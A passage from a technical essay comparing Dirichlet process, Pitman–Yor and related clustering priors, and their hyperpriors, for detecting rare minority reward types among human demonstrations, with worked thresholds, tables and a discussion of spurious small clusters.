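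The running example shows why. If a minority keeps a fixed share of the data, the evidence for a second type grows in proportion to N, while the extra penalty from the hyperprior grows like log log N. At 5 nats per demonstration and a 1% share, the fully merged partition still has a higher posterior probability than the exactly correct one, but the partitions with more than one cluster have a higher total probability than the merged one. As N grows, the posterior probability of at least two types tends to 1, but the posterior can still assign many of the minority's members to the wrong cluster.

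The proposition concerns only the number of clusters, so two clusters could in principle be two halves of the majority. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) rules this out for a fixed α when the types differ only in location. Each true type then has one large cluster of its own, and the share of observations outside those clusters shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√N. The total number of clusters still grows like α log N, at least when α is large enough. Ascolani leaves the extension to a hyperprior as future work.

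Neither result gives the number of demonstrations needed to detect a particular minority. A type with a 1% share is missing from 37% of samples of a hundred, and in most of the others it has only one or two members. Both results also assume a fixed, finite list of types. If rarer and rarer preferences keep appearing as more people are recorded, there will always be only a few demonstrations of the newest ones.

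### Choosing a hyperprior by counting clusters

Most methods for choosing a hyperprior start from the number of clusters the analyst expects. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, chooses a Gamma distribution for α that matches a stated mean and variance for the number of clusters, but some pairs of mean and variance can't be matched. For example, a mean of 6.5 clusters among a hundred units requires a variance of at least 4.5, because the number of clusters varies that much even when α is known exactly.

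The hyperprior's variance affects the detection of a rare type more than an analyst might expect. The table gives the effective α for a second cluster at N = 100 under several hyperpriors, along with the resulting threshold in the running example.

| Hyperprior | Expected clusters | Effective α | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 1) | 5.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Gamma(1, 1) | 4.8 | 0.17 | 7 |
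| Gamma matched to mean 5, variance 5 | 5 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Gamma matched to mean 5, variance 20 | 5 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Stirling-gamma, a = 4, b = 1 | 4 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Stirling-gamma, a = 1, b = 0.25 | 4 | 0.13 | 7 |
| Jeffreys prior | about 50 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Gamma(0.01, 0.01) | 2.1 | 0.002 | 9 |

Two analysts who both expect five clusters can differ fivefold in effective α, and the less certain analyst's hyperprior makes a minority harder to separate. This is because a more spread-out hyperprior puts more probability near zero, which is the region that matters when the data form a single cluster.

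The Jeffreys prior, a standard "objective" prior, is an extreme case. *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Vicentini and Jermyn, 2025) derives it for α. Its distribution over cluster counts is roughly symmetric around N/2, or about fifty groups here, but it penalizes putting a minority in a second cluster more heavily than Gamma(1, 1) does.

Some analysts set both Gamma parameters close to zero, as in the last row, because the result looks uninformative. This is best avoided because the prior probability of a single cluster then approaches 1, as Vicentini and Jermyn prove. With Gamma(0.01, 0.01), that probability is already 94% for a hundred demonstrations, although the mean of α is 1.

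### Choosing it by shares of the population

Vicentini and Jermyn prefer to start from how the population divides among types, which does not depend on how many people the analyst samples. If w is the share of the population that belongs to a randomly chosen person's type, then for a given α, the probability that w exceeds t is (1 − t)^α. At α = 1, a random person has a 50% chance of belonging to a type that makes up more than half the population. The chance is 93% at α = 0.1 and 12.5% at α = 3.

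Their method divides the values of α into ranges with different implications for the first two shares. In the most probable outcomes, two types account for nearly everyone when α is below 1, and both shares are tiny when α is above 2. The analyst assigns a probability to each range and solves for the hyperprior. Assigning one third each to α below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2 gives roughly Gamma(1.81, 1.04). In the running example, this hyperprior has an effective α of 0.32 and leaves the threshold at six.

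Lee checks what the prior implies about both the number of clusters and the division of the population, because the first can be sensible even when the second is implausible. For a hundred units, Gamma(1, 1) implies about 4.8 clusters, which sounds moderately diverse. It also implies a 59% chance that a random unit belongs to a component holding over half the population, and a 30% chance that the component holds over 90%.

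When the first of these chances exceeds a limit the analyst set in advance (40% in the paper's examples), Lee's procedure searches for a compromise between the two judgments. In one example with 50 units, an analyst expects five clusters with a variance of 10, and the matching hyperprior gives a 50% chance of belonging to a majority component. The compromise lowers the chance to 40% and raises the expected count to 5.9. It also increases the effective α for a second cluster from 0.28 to 0.45, which reduces the penalty for separating a minority by about half a nat.

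A Dirichlet process uses a single parameter, α, to control both the number of clusters and how much the largest one dominates, so it cannot combine few clusters with little dominance. When one reward type does dominate, an analyst who builds that belief into the prior will choose a small α, which makes the remaining types harder to find. The added difficulty is modest for any one type, but it affects the people whose preferences the analyst knows least about.

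### How much the hyperprior matters in practice

Published simulations seem to differ on how strongly the hyperprior affects the result. Zito and colleagues grouped 149 ants by their interactions on four separate days. Two fixed values of α, implying 3 and 40 expected clusters, gave clearly different posteriors, while two Stirling-gamma hyperpriors with the same expected counts gave virtually identical ones. Under the hyperprior with 3 expected clusters, the best partitions had 16 to 21 clusters.

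The update rule explains the agreement. All four days shared one α, so with b = 0.2 the rule gives the average number of clusters found a weight of 4/4.2, or 95%, and the prior expectation the remaining 5%. This weighting helps only if the data determine the number of clusters.

In Lee's simulations, they often did not. Each data set had 100 sites, such as schools in a trial, drawn from 5, 10 or 30 components, with a noisy estimate of each site's effect. The table shows the average posterior number of clusters at the highest noise level.

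| True components | Gamma(1, 1) | Gamma matched to the true count | Compromise with population shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 25.2 | 25.2 |

With a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior, the posterior probability of a single cluster was about 72% regardless of the true number of clusters. The matched hyperprior gave an estimate close to 30 mainly because the analyst had supplied that number. In runs with ten true components and a wider prior on the average effect, raising the expected number of clusters from 5 to 20 increased the posterior mean from 1.5 to 15.

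Gamma(1, 1) still performed poorly when the noise was reduced, with an average count of 1.3 for all three designs at the lowest noise level. The components overlapped, and a single broad normal distribution could describe the sites well enough. These effects are one-dimensional, and demonstrations with several reward weights may be easier to tell apart, but the same problem can occur if a flexible majority cluster covers the minority's behaviour.

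Lee also ran a version closer to a majority with minorities around it. One component held 60 of the 100 sites, and four smaller components held the other 40. At the lowest noise level, Gamma(1, 1) gave a single cluster a probability of 31% when the large component's position varied between data sets, and 84% when it was always in the middle. Small groups on both sides of a majority can look like its two tails, so minorities with opposite preferences may make each other harder to detect.

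The hyperprior has a strong effect in these simulations but a weak one on the running example's threshold because the effect of α grows with the number of clusters added. Separating one minority multiplies the odds by α. Going from one cluster to thirty multiplies them by α²⁹, so even a modest change in α changes these odds greatly. An analyst estimating the number of reward types should therefore report results under several hyperpriors. For detecting one well-defined minority, the information in each demonstration matters far more than the hyperprior.

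### Should the hyperprior depend on the sample size?

Vicentini and Jermyn object to hyperpriors based on cluster counts because the number of clusters grows with the sample size N. For ten observations, a Gamma(10, 1) hyperprior spreads probability widely over the possible counts, but for a hundred it concentrates on a smaller part of the range. An analyst who wants to keep the same belief about the count must change the hyperprior whenever N changes, so there is no single prior for a system that keeps receiving demonstrations. There is also no obvious N to use when several data sets of different sizes share one α, as they might if a company recorded drivers in several cities.

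Zito and colleagues accept a related drawback in their own method. When the Stirling-gamma's reference size equals N, the model for 100 demonstrations differs from the model for 101 with one left out, so the prior does not give a coherent rule for predicting whether the next person will belong to a new type. They consider this a limitation for extrapolating to a wider population but less of a problem for grouping the people already observed.

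Lee defends choosing the hyperprior by the expected number of clusters when a study has a fixed list of units. N is then definite, and someone who knows a set of schools, for example, may be able to say how many groups to expect among them. Weight-based hyperpriors can also go wrong. In the noisy simulations, one chosen only for its population shares gave about 3.4 clusters whether the true number was 5, 10 or 30, and none of its 95% intervals contained 30.

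The two sides partly agree. Lee accepts that weights are the better starting point when data accumulate or several data sets share α, while Vicentini and Jermyn accept that counts are still useful and that an analyst could use both. By this division, counts suit a fixed survey of a hundred drivers, and weights suit a deployed system that keeps learning from new users.

Whether an analyst keeps the original hyperprior or matches it again as the data set grows may hardly matter for detecting a first minority. Suppose the analyst expects five clusters among 100 demonstrations, with a variance of 10, and so uses a Gamma(1.67, 1.65) hyperprior. If the data set grows to 10,000 demonstrations, this hyperprior implies nearly ten clusters, while matching it again to the same mean and variance gives roughly Gamma(2.2, 5.1). The effective α for a second cluster is about 0.15 with either hyperprior.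 The new hyperprior's lower mean reduces the effective α, but its smaller spread relative to that mean raises it again.

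## Pitman–Yor and other priors on group sizes

Analysts who expect rare reward types sometimes replace the Dirichlet process with a Pitman–Yor process. The usual reason, given by Grazian, is that the Pitman–Yor process better estimates the number of rare or small clusters. This is true for a population with many rare types, but when there is one majority and one minority, a Pitman–Yor prior makes any minority of two or more slightly harder to separate because it favours isolated demonstrations over small groups.

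### Where the reputation comes from

Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010), in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*, compare how fast the number of clusters grows under different priors. Under the Dirichlet process it grows like α log N, and under the Pitman–Yor process like N^σ. With α = θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the expected numbers are:

| Demonstrations | Dirichlet process | Pitman–Yor process |
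|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 69.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 224 |

Many of the extra clusters are tiny. Among a hundred demonstrations, the expected number of clusters with only one member is about eleven under the Pitman–Yor process and one under the Dirichlet process.

The same difference appears in the population shares. Under a Pitman–Yor prior, the population share of a randomly chosen demonstrator's type follows a Beta(1 − σ, θ + σ) distribution. With the values above, a random demonstrator has a 28% chance of belonging to a type that makes up less than 5% of the population, compared with 5% under the Dirichlet process. The chances are 13% and 1% for types that make up less than 1% of the population, and 18% and 50% for types that make up more than half.

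These properties suit data whose types are observed directly, such as the words in Teh's language model. Lu, Li and Dunson (2018), in *Reducing over-clustering via the powered Chinese restaurant process*, point out that much of the research on generalisations of the Dirichlet process concerns directly observed types, and that it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to hidden clusters. Reward types are hidden, so a heavier tail helps a minority only if it improves the odds of separating the minority's demonstrations from the majority's.

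### The odds of one particular split

De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, give the Pitman–Yor probability of a partition into k clusters of sizes n_1, …, n_k. It is the product of two parts:

- (θ + σ)(θ + 2σ) … (θ + (k − 1)σ) / [(θ + 1)(θ + 2) … (θ + N − 1)], which depends on the number of clusters;
- (1 − σ)(2 − σ) … (n_j − 1 − σ) for each cluster j, which depends on its size.

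Suppose k clusters exist and the analyst considers moving m particular demonstrations out of the majority's cluster into a new one. Dividing the Pitman–Yor odds of this split by the Dirichlet process odds gives approximately

(θ + kσ)/α × Γ(m − σ) / (Γ(1 − σ) Γ(m)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation leaves out a factor close to (N/(N − m))^σ, which is only 1.05 for ten demonstrations in a hundred.

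The seating rule explains both parts of the formula. With one existing cluster, θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the first minority demonstration opens a new cluster with weight 1.5, instead of 1 under the Dirichlet process. The discount then lowers the weight with which each later member joins, from 1 to 0.5 for the second, from 2 to 1.5 for the third, and from 3 to 2.5 for the fourth. By the tenth member, these reductions have multiplied the odds by 0.185, which outweighs the initial gain. The table shows the overall factor for several group sizes.

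| Minority size m | 1 existing cluster | 3 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

With one existing cluster, the Pitman–Yor prior favours separating a single demonstration but disfavours separating two or more. In the running example, the net support for separating six minority demonstrations falls from 1.4 nats to 0.4, which lowers the odds in favour of the split from about 4:1 to 1.5:1. The threshold stays at six. With 10,000 demonstrations, it rises from 189 to 192.

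Leaving the group's membership open doesn't reverse the result. Under the Dirichlet process, partitions with exactly two clusters are together 5.2 times as probable as a single cluster of a hundred. Under the Pitman–Yor process they are 3 times as probable, and half of that probability comes from partitions that put one demonstration in a cluster by itself. A 90–10 split, summed over all memberships, is 1/9 as probable as a single cluster under the Dirichlet process and about 1/31 under the Pitman–Yor process.

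Yet the expected number of clusters of exactly ten is twice as high under the Pitman–Yor process as under the Dirichlet process, 0.20 per hundred demonstrations against 0.10. These clusters mostly occur in partitions that contain many other clusters. A population with one majority and one minority has few clusters, and the Pitman–Yor prior assigns low probability to any population with so few.

The comparison so far uses the same strength for both priors, which makes the expected number of clusters four times as large under the Pitman–Yor process. An analyst who expects about five clusters among a hundred demonstrations and also wants σ = 0.5 must lower θ to about −0.35, a permitted value. The weight for opening a second cluster is then only 0.15. The prior penalty for separating ten demonstrations is 3.5 nats larger than under the Dirichlet process, and the threshold in the running example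 rises to seven. For a given expected number of clusters, the heavier tail makes a lone minority harder to find.

### When there are many rare types

Under the Pitman–Yor prior, each additional cluster raises the weight for opening another by σ. For a group of ten, the factor in the table exceeds 1 once about nine clusters exist. If the data already contained twenty reward types, the Pitman–Yor prior would favour separating a new group of five three times as strongly as the Dirichlet process does. The difference is 1.1 nats, or about a fifth of the evidence in one minority demonstration.

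De Blasi and colleagues regard this dependence on the number of clusters as the main conceptual advantage of such priors. With a fixed α, the Dirichlet process gives the next demonstration the same chance of starting a new cluster whether the previous hundred form one cluster or fifty. The number of clusters already found indicates how varied the population is, so it seems reasonable for the prior to depend on it.

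However, a hyperprior on α provides similar feedback. Under the Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior of the previous section, the effective α rises about sixfold, from 0.17 with one cluster to 1.0 with five. The Pitman–Yor weight, with θ and σ fixed, rises only from 1.5 to 3.5. An analyst who wants the prior to respond to variety can infer α without discounting small clusters.

*MCMC for Normalized Random Measure Mixture Models* (2013) explains that in a related prior, the normalised generalised gamma process, a larger σ increases the variance of the number of clusters and reinforces clusters that are already large. *Personalized Treatment Selection via Product Partition Models with Covariates* (2022) calls this a trade-off between the number of clusters and reinforcement. Under the Pitman–Yor prior, the next demonstration is 7 times as likely to join a cluster of seven as a cluster of one when σ = 0,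 and 13 times as likely when σ = 0.5.

A Pitman–Yor prior with low strength can still merge a real group into another. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) reports a simulation with three true clusters in two dimensions and the strength set to 0.01. The true partition was no longer a mode of the posterior. A region built to cover 90% of the posterior excluded the true partition but contained the one that merged the two leftmost clusters.

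A prior that readily creates singletons will also produce some spurious small clusters when there are only a few real types. *Posterior Distribution for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (2019) derives a lower bound on this tendency, with an extra term under the Pitman–Yor process.

### Learning the discount from the data

An analyst can also put a prior on σ, as Teh does with a uniform distribution. If all N demonstrations share one cluster, their probability under the Pitman–Yor process falls as σ increases, roughly in proportion to N^(−σ)/Γ(1 − σ), so the posterior shifts toward small values of σ. With θ = 1, N = 100 and a uniform prior, the posterior mean of σ given a single cluster is 0.17.

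The odds of a second cluster are then an average over this posterior. For a group of ten, the average is 0.74 times the Dirichlet process odds, compared with an exact value of 0.29 times when σ is fixed at 0.5. The extra penalty therefore falls from 1.2 nats to 0.3. A prior on σ removes most of this penalty in a population with one majority and one minority because the inferred process is close to a Dirichlet process. In a population with many small types, the data support a larger σ, which makes further types easier to add.

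*Empirical and Full Bayes estimation of the type of a Pitman-Yor process* (2022) proves that, as the sample grows, the posterior for σ concentrates around a value determined by the data, under suitable conditions. However, *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) shows that the estimate of a population's distribution is biased when the shares of successive types shrink too slowly, and that a larger σ makes the bias worse. Estimating σ or giving it a prior does not remove the bias. Both papers study types that the analyst observes directly, but in reward learning the analyst must also tell the types apart.

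### Why these priors favour unequal groups

Lee and Sang trace the preference for unequal clusters to two properties. One is exchangeability in product form, where the prior is a product of one factor per cluster and so does not depend on the order of the demonstrations. The other is projectivity, which means that deleting one demonstration from the prior for 100 gives the prior for 99.

In the three-demonstration example from the first section, the first two demonstrations share a cluster with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, the same as if there were no third.

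Their theorem covers Gibbs partitions, the general class of priors with this product form. One partition is more balanced than another if it can be reached from the other by moving demonstrations one at a time from larger clusters to smaller ones.

For the Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes, a short calculation shows why. Moving one demonstration from a cluster of size a to a cluster of size b multiplies the probability of the partition by

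(b − σ) / (a − 1 − σ),

which is less than 1 whenever the move makes the sizes more equal. Starting from clusters of 99 and 1, moving a second demonstration into the small cluster divides the probability by 98 under the Dirichlet process and by 195 under the Pitman–Yor process with σ = 0.5. By the time the small cluster takes its tenth member, the divisors are 10 and 10.5. The discount therefore mainly penalises a cluster's first few additions, which is the stage a rare reward type has to get through.

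A larger σ always strengthens the preference for unequal clusters. In Lee and Sang's ranking, the Pitman–Yor process favours them most, followed by the Dirichlet process and then by mixtures of finite mixtures, which correspond to negative values of σ. Inferring α or σ under a hyperprior changes the strength of this preference but does not remove it, because an average over priors that each favour unequal clusters also favours them.

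A prior that favours unequal clusters can still impose a penalty of 32.7 nats for separating ten demonstrations from ninety. The theorem compares only partitions with the same number of clusters, so it ranks a 90–10 split above a 50–50 split but does not compare either with a single cluster of a hundred. Absorption depends on the comparison with a single cluster, where most of the penalty comes from specifying which ten demonstrations are in the smaller cluster.

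Lee and Sang also distinguish the probability of one partition from the total probability of all partitions with the same cluster sizes. They argue that the first is the relevant quantity because it enters the posterior for a partition. Their argument is right for assignment but not for detection.

### The same test for other priors

Researchers have proposed several priors with a weaker preference for large clusters. For the running example, with N = 100 and one existing cluster, the table gives each prior's partition cost in nats and the number of minority demonstrations it requires at 5 nats of evidence and a reward cost of 6.

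| Prior | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 50 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.5, θ = 1 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 33.9 | 52.0 | 71.8 | 6 |
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 32.7 | 50.5 | 70.0 | 6 |
| Mixture of finite mixtures | 8.6 | 22.1 | 34.5 | 51.7 | 70.8 | 7 |
| Balance-neutral | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 15 |
| Uniform process, θ = 1 (average order) | 20.1 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 9 |
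| Powered process, r = 0.9, α = 1 | 4.1 | 17.7 | 29.4 | 45.5 | 63.0 | 5 |

Weakening the prior's preference for large clusters mostly makes fairly large groups easier to detect. Only the powered process lowers the threshold for detecting a small minority.

### Mixtures of finite mixtures

A mixture of finite mixtures assumes that the population has a finite but unknown number of reward types, K. The analyst chooses a prior for K and a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter γ for the types' shares. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, show that the model has its own seating rule. When n − 1 demonstrations occupy t clusters, the next one

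- joins an existing cluster of size n_j with weight n_j + γ;
- opens a new cluster with weight γ V_n(t + 1)/V_n(t).

The coefficients V_n(t) come from a sum over K that a computer can evaluate in advance.

The table uses γ = 1 and a geometric prior on K with a mean of ten, as in Miller and Harrison's simulation. With these settings, the hundredth demonstration opens a second cluster with weight 0.018, compared with 1 under the Dirichlet process. Once the cluster exists, it grows more easily, because its second member joins with weight 2 instead of 1. The extra penalty relative to the Dirichlet process is therefore 4.0 nats for a single demonstration, 1.8 for a group of ten and 0.8 for a group of fifty.

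Under a mixture of finite mixtures, the penalty for opening a cluster is high because, with two types and γ = 1, every division of the hundred demonstrations between the types is equally probable, from 0–100 to 100–0. Only a few of these divisions include a very small group, so such groups receive little probability. The Dirichlet process puts much more of its two-cluster probability on splits such as 99–1 and 98–2. A mixture of finite mixtures is therefore worse at detecting a rare minority, even though its prior mean is ten reward types in the population.

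A smaller γ helps slightly. Grazian recommends a value below 1, such as 1/2, which lowers the penalty for a singleton from 8.6 nats to 7.4 but barely changes the penalty for a group of ten. The dynamic mixture version sets γ to α/K, so a population with more types tends to have more unequal shares. Grazian describes it as a natural generalisation of the Dirichlet process mixture.

The model is still exchangeable and projective, but it drops the assumption that new types may keep appearing without limit. A sampler that moves one demonstration at a time would also find it harder to leave the merged state, because it would propose a new cluster about once in 5,400 attempts instead of once in 100. By the earlier rough estimate for Choi and Kim's algorithm, the first of ten minority demonstrations would then take more than 200,000 passes to leave the majority's cluster. Miller and Harrison recommend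 split–merge moves for this reason.

Miller and Harrison's simulation drew up to 1,000 points from a mixture of three normal distributions. The Dirichlet process mixture tended to add tiny extra clusters, while the posterior of the mixture of finite mixtures concentrated on three. This shows that the mixture of finite mixtures avoids false small groups, but it doesn't show that the model finds real ones, because the smallest true group held 25% of the data. Miller and Harrison expect the Dirichlet process to have advantages when the population contains infinitely many types.

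### A prior that is neutral about balance

As γ grows, the types' shares become equal, and the mixture of finite mixtures approaches a prior that Lee and Sang call balance-neutral. They prove that priors of this kind are the only exchangeable and projective ones that give the same probability to all partitions with the same number of clusters. The seating rule gives each existing cluster a weight of 1, whatever its size, and gives a new cluster a weight that depends on the prior for the number of types.

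Lee and Sang suggest this prior as noninformative about balance, but it is far from noninformative about whether a minority exists. If the population has two types, each demonstration is equally likely to belong to either, so any particular pattern of memberships has a probability of about 1 in 2^100. With K equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable of mean 3, as in Lee and Sang's illustration, the log prior probability of a particular split is 67.5 nats lower than that of no split, whether the split separates one demonstration or fifty.

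Detecting the minority in the running example then takes 15 minority demonstrations instead of 6. The difference grows with the data set because each extra demonstration adds log 2 (0.69 nats) to the penalty, even if it obviously belongs to the majority. With 1,000 demonstrations, the minority needs 140 members, compared with 24 under the Dirichlet process. Under a prior that favors equal shares, the absence of a large second group is strong evidence that there is no second group.

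The priors in Lee and Sang's experiment are not projective, but as with the Stirling-gamma hyperprior, this matters little for grouping a fixed data set. The task was to match 4,116 survey records to the 1,000 people they described, using only sex, birth year, birth month, race and state of residence. The prior that favoured balanced partitions gave an estimate of 952 people, with 4.3% of the true matches missed and 4.6% of the proposed matches wrong. The prior that favoured unbalanced partitions gave an estimate of 1,059 people, with 4.9% of the true matches missed and 3.0% of the proposed matches wrong.

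The balanced version produced fewer singletons, so it merged more records that belonged to different people. A rare reward type would face a similar risk of being merged with others. Unlike in reward learning, every true group was small, and there was no majority group to absorb the others. *Large-scale entity resolution via microclustering Ewens--Pitman random partitions* (2025) adapts the Pitman–Yor partition law to the same kind of record-matching problem.

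### The uniform process

The uniform process also ignores the sizes of existing clusters, but it uses a fixed weight for new ones. When k clusters exist, the next demonstration joins each of them with probability 1/(k + θ) and opens a new one with probability θ/(k + θ). Wallach and colleagues prove that the expected number of clusters grows like √(2θN). Their simulations suggest that, in large samples, clusters of every size are about equally common.

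This rule is not exchangeable, so the probability of a partition depends on the order in which demonstrations arrive. With θ = 1, a newcomer joins the only existing cluster with probability 1/2. Once a second cluster exists, the newcomer joins each of the two with probability 1/3. Every demonstration that arrives after the second cluster forms therefore adds log 1.5, or 0.41 nats, to the partition cost, whichever of the two it joins.

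The penalty for separating the ten minority demonstrations is 3.6 nats if they arrive last and 39.7 nats if the first two demonstrations belong to different types. Over random orders, it averages 36.8 nats. The average penalty is lower than under the Dirichlet process for minorities of about 13 or more members, and higher for smaller ones.

Wallach and colleagues tested how much order matters, using 1,000 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology. They sampled partitions from the posterior and calculated each one's prior probability under 5,000 orderings. The log probability varied much less between orderings than between partitions. This suggests that order matters little when clustering that collection, but it doesn't rule out a large effect when the choice is between one cluster and two, as in the calculation above.

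They then fitted a document model to the 1,000 abstracts and tested it on 200 others. The uniform process gave the new abstracts a higher probability than the Dirichlet process at every value of θ they tried, and it found more clusters. The better prediction suggests that the extra clusters captured real structure. However, the true groups were unknown, so the test could not show whether the model recovered rare ones.

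### The powered process

In the powered Dirichlet process, a newcomer joins an existing cluster of size n_j with weight n_j^r and starts a new cluster with weight α. Poux-Medard, Velcin and Loudcher (2021) derive this rule in *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions* and show that it gives the Dirichlet process at r = 1 and the uniform process at r = 0. They argue that the Pitman–Yor process doesn't control the advantage of large clusters, because subtracting a constant from each size leaves the weight a linear function of size. With r = 0.5 in the powered process, a newcomer is 3.2 times as likely to join a cluster of 90 as a cluster of 9, compared with 10 times under the Dirichlet process.

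Except at r = 1, the sequential rule is not exchangeable. Lu and colleagues' algorithm deals with this by reassigning each item as though it had arrived last. A sampler that works in this way gives a partition a prior weight proportional to

α^k × [(n_1 − 1)! × … × (n_k − 1)!]^r,

which does not depend on order, although it is still not projective. With α = 1, the partition cost of any group is then exactly r times its cost under the Dirichlet process. This makes r a much more powerful control than α or σ, which change only part of the cost.

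In the running example, the threshold falls from six demonstrations to five at r = 0.9 and to four at r = 0.8. The effect persists in large data sets. At 5 nats per demonstration, the smallest share for which the posterior favours the exact split falls from 1.8% to about 1% at r = 0.9.

The reduction applies to every split, including splits of the majority into arbitrary halves. The prior odds of exactly two clusters against one rise from about 5 to 1 under the Dirichlet process to about 950 to 1 at r = 0.9. The analyst then nearly assumes that a second type exists, so finding one is weaker evidence than under the Dirichlet process.

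The penalty for splitting off a minority also depends on how the sampler handles order, so two programs that use the same seating rule can give very different results. At r = 0 and α = 1, no split is penalized if the sampler reassigns each item as though it were last. Wallach and colleagues instead keep one fixed order and account for how each reassignment affects later items, which gives the average penalty of 36.8 nats for a group of ten.

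Poux-Medard and colleagues tested values of r on simulated points and on the map positions of 4,300 Roman funerary inscriptions containing the string "Antoni". In simulations with both dense and spread-out groups, lower values of r separated the groups in dense areas better. On the inscriptions, r = 1 missed most of the regional clusters they expected, and r = 0.9 found them. At r = 0.8, Italy split into three clusters and Britain became a separate one. The map has no correct number of regions, so the choice of r depends on how much detail the historian wants.

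Lu and colleagues use the same rule for the opposite purpose, setting r above 1 to remove small clusters that they regard as artefacts. They choose r by cross-validation with a loss that favours fewer clusters. In a simulation with three overlapping normal distributions, the Dirichlet process overestimated the number of clusters, while the powered version put a relatively high probability on three. At r = 1.1, the prior penalty for separating ten minority demonstrations in the running example would be 35.9 nats, and the threshold would rise to seven.

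## Telling a real small group from a spurious one

A prior that can give a real minority its own cluster can also produce small clusters that don't correspond to any real group. If a sampler puts 95 demonstrations in one cluster and five in another, the five may come from people who want something different, or from members of the majority who happened to behave unusually. Many analysts routinely delete such clusters, which removes real groups along with spurious ones.

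### A second cluster in data of one type

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, studied data with no groups, where every observation comes from a standard normal distribution. Their model is a Dirichlet process mixture with α = 1, whose clusters are normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown means. The base measure for those means is a standard normal. One cluster could describe the data perfectly, but the posterior probability of exactly one cluster does not approach 1 as the sample grows.

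To see why, compare the single cluster with the partitions that set one observation apart:

1. Each of these partitions has prior odds of 1 to N − 1 against the single cluster. There are N of them, so their prior odds add up to about 1, however large N is.
2. Setting an observation apart costs little likelihood. In large samples, the split multiplies the likelihood by at least 1/√2, a loss of no more than 0.35 nats.
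3. The posterior odds of these partitions therefore stay above about 0.7, and the probability of a single cluster cannot settle above 0.59.

Miller and Harrison give a looser limit of 0.74 because their proof counts only half the weight of these partitions. They then show that the probability of one cluster falls to 0. Partitions that set apart two, three or more observations also add to the odds of a second cluster. Summed over all possible memberships, the prior odds of a group of k are about 1/k, and the data do not reduce them on average. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the odds of a second cluster eventually pass any value. They grow slowly, since the sum is only 5.2 after 99 terms and 9.8 after 9,999.

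Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, argue that spurious small clusters come mainly from the prior's preference for unequal cluster sizes, rather than from the increase in the expected number of clusters with sample size. When a Dirichlet process divides a hundred demonstrations into two clusters, the smaller has five or fewer members 45% of the time.

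### How far the result extends

The second of these papers covers Pitman–Yor mixtures with fixed σ and θ. If the data come from a finite number of types, the posterior probability of exactly that number of clusters does not converge to 1. The theorem applies to many kinds of data, including any discrete distribution for which at least one outcome is possible under every parameter value, provided that the base measure is continuous. Softmax demonstrations of a fixed length meet this condition when the environment has finitely many states and actions, because every available action has positive probability. A model like Choi and Kim's is therefore inconsistent for the number of reward types if α is fixed, although a hyperprior can restore consistency in some models.

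Yang, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *On Posterior Inference for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture*, bound the ratio between the posterior probabilities of s + 1 clusters and s clusters. For one-dimensional normal clusters with a uniform base measure of width L, the lower bound is proportional to

- α / (sL) under the Dirichlet process;
- α / (sL) + σ / L under the Pitman–Yor process.

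The extra term does not shrink as s grows, so the discount favours adding another cluster no matter how many the data already have. A wider base measure lowers both bounds. Vague priors on rewards, which make real minorities hard to find, therefore also give some protection against false ones.

These bounds hold even if the data do not come from a mixture, but they include an unspecified constant, so an analyst cannot use them to predict how many false clusters to expect.

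### How often to expect a false group

A short calculation gives a more usable limit. Suppose all the demonstrations share one reward function, itself a draw from the base measure. For any set of demonstrations chosen in advance, the likelihood ratio for splitting them off then averages exactly 1 over repeated data sets. The average posterior odds of a false split therefore equal its prior odds. For N = 100, the total odds of all splits of a given size against the merged partition average:

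| Size of false group | Dirichlet process, α = 1 | With a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior | Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.5, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The Pitman–Yor process produces more false singletons than the Dirichlet process but fewer false groups of five or ten.

These averages come from a very uneven distribution. In the running example, an ordinary majority demonstration fits a new cluster roughly 400 times worse than it fits the majority cluster. The average reaches 1 only because a few odd demonstrations fit a new cluster far better than the majority cluster. Most data sets of one type therefore contain no convincing false group, but a few contain a very convincing one.

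The average also implies that, at α = 1, the chance that any false group of five reaches odds of c to 1 against the merged partition is at most 0.21/c. For odds of 20 to 1, this bound is about 1%.

### Simulations at ordinary sample sizes

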